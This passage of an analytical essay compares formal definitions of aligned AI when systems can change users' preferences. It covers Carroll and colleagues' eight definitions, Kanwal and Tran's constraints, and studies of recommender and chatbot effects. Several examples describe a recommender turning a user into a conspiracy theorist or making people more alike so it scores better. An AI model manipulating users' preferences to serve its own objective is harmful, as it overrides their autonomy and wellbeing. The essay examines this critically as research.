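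Planning only one or two steps ahead would protect Bob, but the system would then favour misleading headlines, which get clicks immediately and lose readers' trust only later. YouTube looked into longer planning partly to avoid such clickbait.

### Eight definitions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what an aligned system should aim at. A second example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, helps show how they differ. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy, and he isn't pursuing it. An assistant could push him into becoming a poet, but he would then dislike the life. The table shows what each definition recommends, assuming that Bob starts with his original dislike of conspiracy theories.

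| Preferences that the system should satisfy | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|
| Those he has at each step | Convert him | Leave him alone |
| Those he ends up with | Convert him | Push him |
| Those he starts with | Leave him alone | Push him |
| Those he would have had without the system | Leave him alone | Push him |
| Those he has at each step, without altering how they develop | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
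| Those he has now, looking one step ahead | Leave him alone | Push him |
| One set that the designers consider correct | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| Every set he could come to have, with none worse off than if the system did nothing | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

A system judged by a person's initial preferences can't alter that standard by changing what the person wants. But satisfying Derek's ambition still requires putting him in a life that will change him. Using initial preferences can also lock someone into his old views. If Bob had been a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would keep him one, and would convert him back if he stopped believing. Relearning his preferences each year might not help, since he would express the same ones.

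The two definitions that leave both men alone do so because they are very cautious. One forbids any change to how a person's preferences would naturally develop, which would rule out much of what a good tutor does. The other, proposed by Carroll and colleagues, allows influence only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among the policies that meet this condition, it picks one that can't be replaced by a policy that is better according to some of those sets without being worse according to others.

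A third example shows a drawback of this caution. Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes being nudged when she is tired, but once she is energised, she wants the trainer to nudge her even at those times. Her scores are the same as Bob's. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone, but no rule based only on the scores can recommend both.

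Carroll and colleagues conclude that each definition either leads to undesirable influence in some cases or is too cautious to be practical. Their examples are simplified and use invented scores, but a single counterexample is enough to show that a definition doesn't always work. Adding up satisfaction can't be defended just by saying that Bob's original self should have scored his conversion far lower than −100. If his original self may choose its scores to win the argument, so may his later self, and each can keep answering the other with more extreme scores. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without having settled these questions.

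Later work has extended the problem and criticised Carroll and colleagues' solution. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) applies the problem to groups, where a system could score better by making people more alike, because less varied preferences may be easier to satisfy. *Constructive Alignment*, a 2026 workshop paper by Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran, objects that the strictest definition, which requires every set of preferences to approve, would probably recommend inaction in most real situations. But that definition can also permit a questionable influence. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but always drinks one less than he aims for. The definition recommends making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three, a result they mark as hard to assess.

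### How the definitions compare with views of autonomy

Scoring by final preferences is closest to a reflection view, since both let a person approve afterwards of what shaped her. But under this definition, her approval counts however the system obtained it, whereas Dworkin and Christman set conditions on how she reflects. Carroll and colleagues' model can't directly represent those conditions. Its reward functions score situations and actions, not the change from one reward function to another, so Bob can't directly express what he thinks of having become a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that letting people evaluate such changes might help to represent autonomy.

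Using the preferences a person would have had without the system resembles a formation view, since it excludes some preferences based on their origin. But it excludes only those that come from the system. If Ines lost interest in teaching because the college was too far away, this definition treats the loss as natural. Using initial preferences doesn't resemble a formation view at all, because the preferences a person starts with could have arisen in any way. Initial preferences are more relevant to whether an influence respected someone at the time, which the influence in the adoption case failed to do.

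None of the eight definitions matches a continuing-control view. In the model, Bob loses his taste for conspiracy theories as soon as the system stops supplying them. A taste that depends so completely on the system hardly seems his own, but no definition takes this dependence into account. Bob also doesn't exercise control when he loses the taste, because he doesn't decide to drop it.

Designers could use a content view to specify the preferences they consider correct, for example by deriving them from Nussbaum's list of central goods. Carroll and colleagues put Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition in the same category, though it relies on idealised reflection rather than a list. The two cautious definitions match none of the views of autonomy, because a system could follow them without anyone deciding which of Bob's preferences are his own. They limit what others may do to him, as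 a rule against paternalism would.

### Steering how preferences develop

Kanwal and Tran think that AI systems can't avoid influencing preferences, so they treat alignment as a matter of steering how preferences develop. Their model separates a person's beliefs from her preferences, which Carroll and colleagues had combined in the cognitive state. It also divides her preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, longer-term commitments that form part of her identity, and abstract values. The system tries to improve her well-being over time, subject to five constraints:

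- conflict between the layers stays within a set limit;
- at the end of the period, she doesn't regret how things went by more than a set amount;
- her preferences don't move too far or too fast from how they would have developed under a baseline policy;
- factual errors that influence her preferences don't get worse;
- the less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it preserves her options.

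The constraint on influence is the most fully worked out. At each step t, it measures the distance Δ(t) between the preferences she is expected to have with the system and those expected under the baseline. No single Δ(t) may exceed a maximum, and their sum may not exceed a budget. The maximum limits how far she can be from the baseline at any moment, although it is meant to limit the speed of change, so she could move all the way to the limit in one step. The budget's problem is that it counts a lasting change again at every step. If a tutor gives a girl a taste for algebra that puts her 0.1 away from the baseline, she will use up a budget of 5 in fifty steps just by keeping the taste.

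Designers could avoid this by choosing a baseline in which a human tutor gives her the same taste, and Kanwal and Tran suggest such a baseline for education. But designers who choose it have already judged that algebra is worth learning to enjoy. Kanwal and Tran say that a no-intervention baseline is unsuitable when a person's existing course leads to structural harm, such as addiction or discrimination, and that the framework can't determine which changes are improvements "without further normative commitments". The framework also counts objective flourishing as part of well-being, so somebody has to decide what flourishing consists of.

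Friedman's example of a wife who condemns her own reluctance to wash the dishes is a good test. Suppose an assistant gradually helps her to stop feeling reluctant. The conflict between her layers of preference falls, she approves of the result afterwards, the change is small, and the assistant need not tell her anything false. Only the requirement to preserve her options gives her much protection, because it applies while her preferences conflict, but it weakens as her reluctance disappears. The assistant could reduce the conflict just as well by helping her question the rule of obedience, and the constraint on conflict does not favour either approach.

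Kanwal and Tran want designers to state their assumptions about good development openly so that others can examine them, and they don't claim that their own constraints are the only correct ones. Stating the assumptions would be better than leaving them hidden in a score for clicks. But who examines them still matters, because a village that values obedience could examine the assistant's settings carefully and approve every one.

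### The case for recommending what people prefer

Recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts and products that billions of people see, raise the related question of what satisfying preferences is supposed to achieve. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, say these systems are usually described as estimating users' preferences and using them to recommend items that are good for users. They point out that this is an argument about welfare, and they think it is defective because research on recommender systems has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related, and relies on outdated economic theories that later work in philosophy and the behavioural sciences contradicts.

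The usual case for learning from clicks assumes that a click reveals a preference and that satisfying that preference makes the user better off. Either assumption can fail even if nobody's preferences change. Someone may click on a headline because it misled him, or want another video that will only keep him awake. The feedback loop adds the problem Elster raised about the authority that gave the fox no grapes. If a platform has led people to want what it supplies, their satisfaction does little to justify supplying it.

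Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, argues that such systems can also influence who people are. If so, a user's wish to keep her current feed doesn't settle whether the platform treated her well, just as Joan's gratitude didn't settle whether her government had treated her well.

### Measured effects

When someone starts choosing differently, her preferences may have changed, she may have learned something about her options, or the system may be offering her different ones. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations by measuring only choices, and most of the recent evidence is clearer about behaviour and beliefs than about preferences.

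The largest measured shift in choices comes from conversations about personal feelings. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and choose whether to discuss it with an AI chatbot or a human stranger. They then assigned the partner at random. In two experiments with 944 people, 70.1% of those who chatted with the AI for five minutes said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who chatted with a human.

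Most of that gap of about 25 percentage points seems to come from people who talked to a human and became more willing to do so again, rather than from people who came to prefer the AI after talking to it. Judging by the group sizes, about 68% of the people assigned to the AI had chosen it beforehand, as had about 62% of those assigned to a human. The share choosing the AI then rose by only about two points in the first group and fell by about seventeen in the second. This comparison is rough because the questions before and after differed slightly.

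Their beliefs had changed as well. People who chatted with a human found their partner less judgmental than they had expected, by an average of 1.23 points on the rating scale. People who chatted with the AI found it more supportive than expected, by 1.07 points. A woman who has always wanted a listener who won't judge her may discover that strangers are less judgmental than she feared and choose one next time, even though what she wants from a listener hasn't changed.

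Shi and colleagues asked about future choices immediately after the conversation, so those experiments can't show how long the shift lasts. They also ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day. Participants' preferences shifted towards talking to AI and away from talking to people, but only when the conversations turned personal. The final survey came at the end of the trial, so it measured the effect of continued use, not whether the shift would last through a month without the chatbot.

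Behaviour can also stay changed because the system has changed its estimate of the user. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) analyses a field experiment in which a video platform temporarily boosted certain reminder videos in its rankings. The effects on users' behaviour continued after the boost ended, which the paper attributes mainly to what the recommender learned from their responses to those videos. The change in recommendations isn't the whole explanation, because users also became more likely to watch what the platform recommended. Still, someone who looked only at what users kept watching might wrongly conclude that they had acquired a lasting taste for late-night entertainment.

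A feed can similarly have a lasting effect on which accounts a person follows. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes a seven-week experiment on the social network X, which randomly assigned active users to the platform's curated feed or to a chronological one. People exposed to the curated feed began following conservative activists, and kept following them after they switched to the chronological feed. They may have come to like those accounts. But following an account takes one click and lasts until the person undoes it, so the persistence could also be inertia. In either case, the old feed still affects what they see in the new one.

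Political attitudes seem harder to change than clicks. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review, reports that experiments on Facebook and Instagram, published in 2023, reduced people's exposure to like-minded sources or to reshared posts but did not make their attitudes less polarised. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) describes a field experiment in which 9,386 users saw either a platform's ordinary ranking or one of five alternatives. The experiment combines records of their activity on the platform with several rounds of surveys, so researchers can check whether a new ranking changes attitudes as well as clicks. Such attitudes still mix beliefs with preferences, since a person may dislike a party because she and its voters want different things or because she is wrong about what they want.

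People's stated preferences about AI itself may be fairly stable. *PRISM-X* (2026) showed 530 people their own descriptions, written about 22 months earlier, of how an AI model should behave, and 92% agreed that these still represented their preferences. However, it is easy to agree with one's own earlier words, and the study had no comparison group that had avoided AI systems in the meantime.

A better test of the assistant that shows Ines only weaving notices would randomly assign half the weavers in a district to receive mixed notices instead. After a few years, the researchers would stop both kinds of notices and wait some months. They would then give everyone the same accurate account of teaching, offer everyone the same places at the college, and see who applied. If the weavers who had seen only weaving notices still applied less often, differences in information or available places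 would be unlikely to explain it, and the assistant would probably have changed what they wanted.
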